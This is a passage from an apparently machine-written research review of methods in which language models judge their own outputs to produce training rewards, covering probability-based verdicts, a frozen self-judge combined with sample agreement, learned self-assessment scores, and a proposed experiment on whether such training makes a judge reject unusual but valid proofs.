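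Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IPO*, replaced the written score with a probability. They asked the model whether a response was suitable and measured the probability of "Yes" relative to "No". Of four responses to a prompt, they used the one with the highest probability as the preferred example for DPO and the one with the lowest as the rejected example. In one of their illustrations, a correct program for Fibonacci numbers received 0.67 and a version with an error received 0.35.

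This method uses the likelihood of the verdict rather than of the response, so an unusual proof can have a very low path likelihood and still receive a high probability of "Yes". The probability also distinguished between responses much better than written scores did, because small models often gave both responses in a pair the same score. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known preferences, Qwen2.5-7B chose correctly 77.7% of the time with the probability and 49.8% with the written score. But the verdicts depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. A prompt meant for another category lowered the same model's accuracy on mathematics from 56% to 21%.

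### A frozen judge and the loss of coverage

In *When Models Judge Themselves*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) combined a written score with agreement among samples. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images as well as text, on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. A frozen copy of the original model acted as the judge, scoring each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, reasoning and use of the image. A solution's reward was the share of eight samples with the same final answer, multiplied by a factor that increased with the judge's score. A solution in the wrong format lost 0.5, about half the highest possible reward.

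With the settings in the paper, the factor only ranges from about 0.94 to 1.03. Suppose the judge gives a score of 0 to five samples with the same wrong answer and a score of 1 to three samples with the right answer. Each wrong solution still gets a reward of 0.59, compared with 0.39 for each right one. With eight samples, the judge can break a tie between answers, but it can't raise a less common answer above a more common one. It has more influence over which of several solutions with the same answer gets the highest reward. A preference for familiar reasoning could affect that choice, but Wu, Shi and colleagues did not measure which kinds of solution gained.

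Training on geometry problems raised accuracy on MathVision, a benchmark of problems with images, from 25.0% to 30.9%. Training on true answers gave 29.1%. On two benchmarks, pass@10 fell under every kind of training in the comparison.

| Training | MathVision, pass@10 | DynaMath, pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 48% |
| True answers | 63% | 43% |
| Majority vote | 58% | 37% |
| Agreement and frozen judge | 64% | 43% |

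Coverage fell about as much with the frozen judge as with true answers, and much less than with a majority vote. Wu, Shi and colleagues attribute part of the loss to problems where the samples and the judge favored the same wrong answer. This is plausible, since the judge began as a copy of the policy and is likely to make the same mistakes. But the comparison doesn't include pass@10 for the judge's score alone, so it can't separate the effect of the judge from the effect of agreement.

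The method may outperform majority voting more because of its formula for comparing samples than because of the judge. The formula gives every sample a negative advantage, with the best ones closest to zero. Each update therefore pushes down the probability of every sampled solution, which tends to preserve entropy. Training without positive advantages had a similar effect in experiments by Jin and colleagues.

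### Training the judge on an outside standard

Some recent methods train a model to evaluate its own work but take the target from elsewhere. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LaSeR*, read a self-assessment from the log-probability of one unused token immediately after a solution. The score is

β_v × (log-probability of the token − c),

where c is the token's average log-probability under the original model and β_v sets the scale. Training pushes this score toward 1 if a checking program accepts the final answer and toward 0 if it doesn't. For example, if c is −23 and β_v is 0.1, the target log-probability is −13 for a correct solution and −23 for a wrong one.

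The score is a log-probability, but the checker sets its target, so an unusual correct solution has the same target as a common one. Yang and colleagues considered using the likelihood of the whole solution relative to the original model, but found this unreliable because it varies with the solution's length. Their method could still put rare solutions at a disadvantage, because the judge learns from solutions sampled from the policy, and few of these may contain unusual reasoning.

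*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the scores that GPT-5.4 would give its answers for qualities such as correctness and coherence. Part of the training changed only the tokens that stated the predicted scores. With about 160 different examples, a measure of agreement with GPT-5.4 rose from 0.52 to 0.61 on one benchmark and by similar or smaller amounts on two others. The target was again something other than the model's own likelihood, but if GPT-5.4 undervalued unusual reasoning, the model would learn to predict lower scores for it.

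### The experiment that is missing

No published study seems to have trained a judge on verdicts weighted by its own likelihood and then tested it on unusual but correct reasoning, though the literature is large and one could easily have been missed. The closest may be *Confidence as a Reward* (2025), in which Du, Li and colleagues built preference pairs from a model's confidence in its final answers and information about which answers were correct. They report that training on these pairs improved the model's judging. Because correctness helped determine the pairs, the result doesn't show what confidence would do alone. An overall improvement also doesn't show how the judge treats rare methods.

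The mathematics of sharpening suggests that training could make a judge more certain of its first opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct. Suppose a judge gives an unusual but valid proof a 30% probability of being valid, and training weights each verdict by the judge's own probability for it. The probability that the judge gives the proof falls to about 16% after one round and 3% after two. If it starts at 60% instead, it rises to 69% and then 84%. The harm therefore depends on how often the judge initially doubts valid but unusual proofs.

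The existing studies don't supply that starting figure. Zhang, Yu and colleagues measured a preference between responses with equal correctness ratings, not whether a judge rejects valid arguments. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little change in taste, but their judges never trained on their own verdicts. A direct experiment would train two copies of a judge on the same verdicts about proofs, weighting the verdicts equally for one copy and by the model's own probabilities for the other. Comparing how often each copy then rejected common and rare valid proofs would show whether the weighting had made the judge less likely to accept unusual reasoning.
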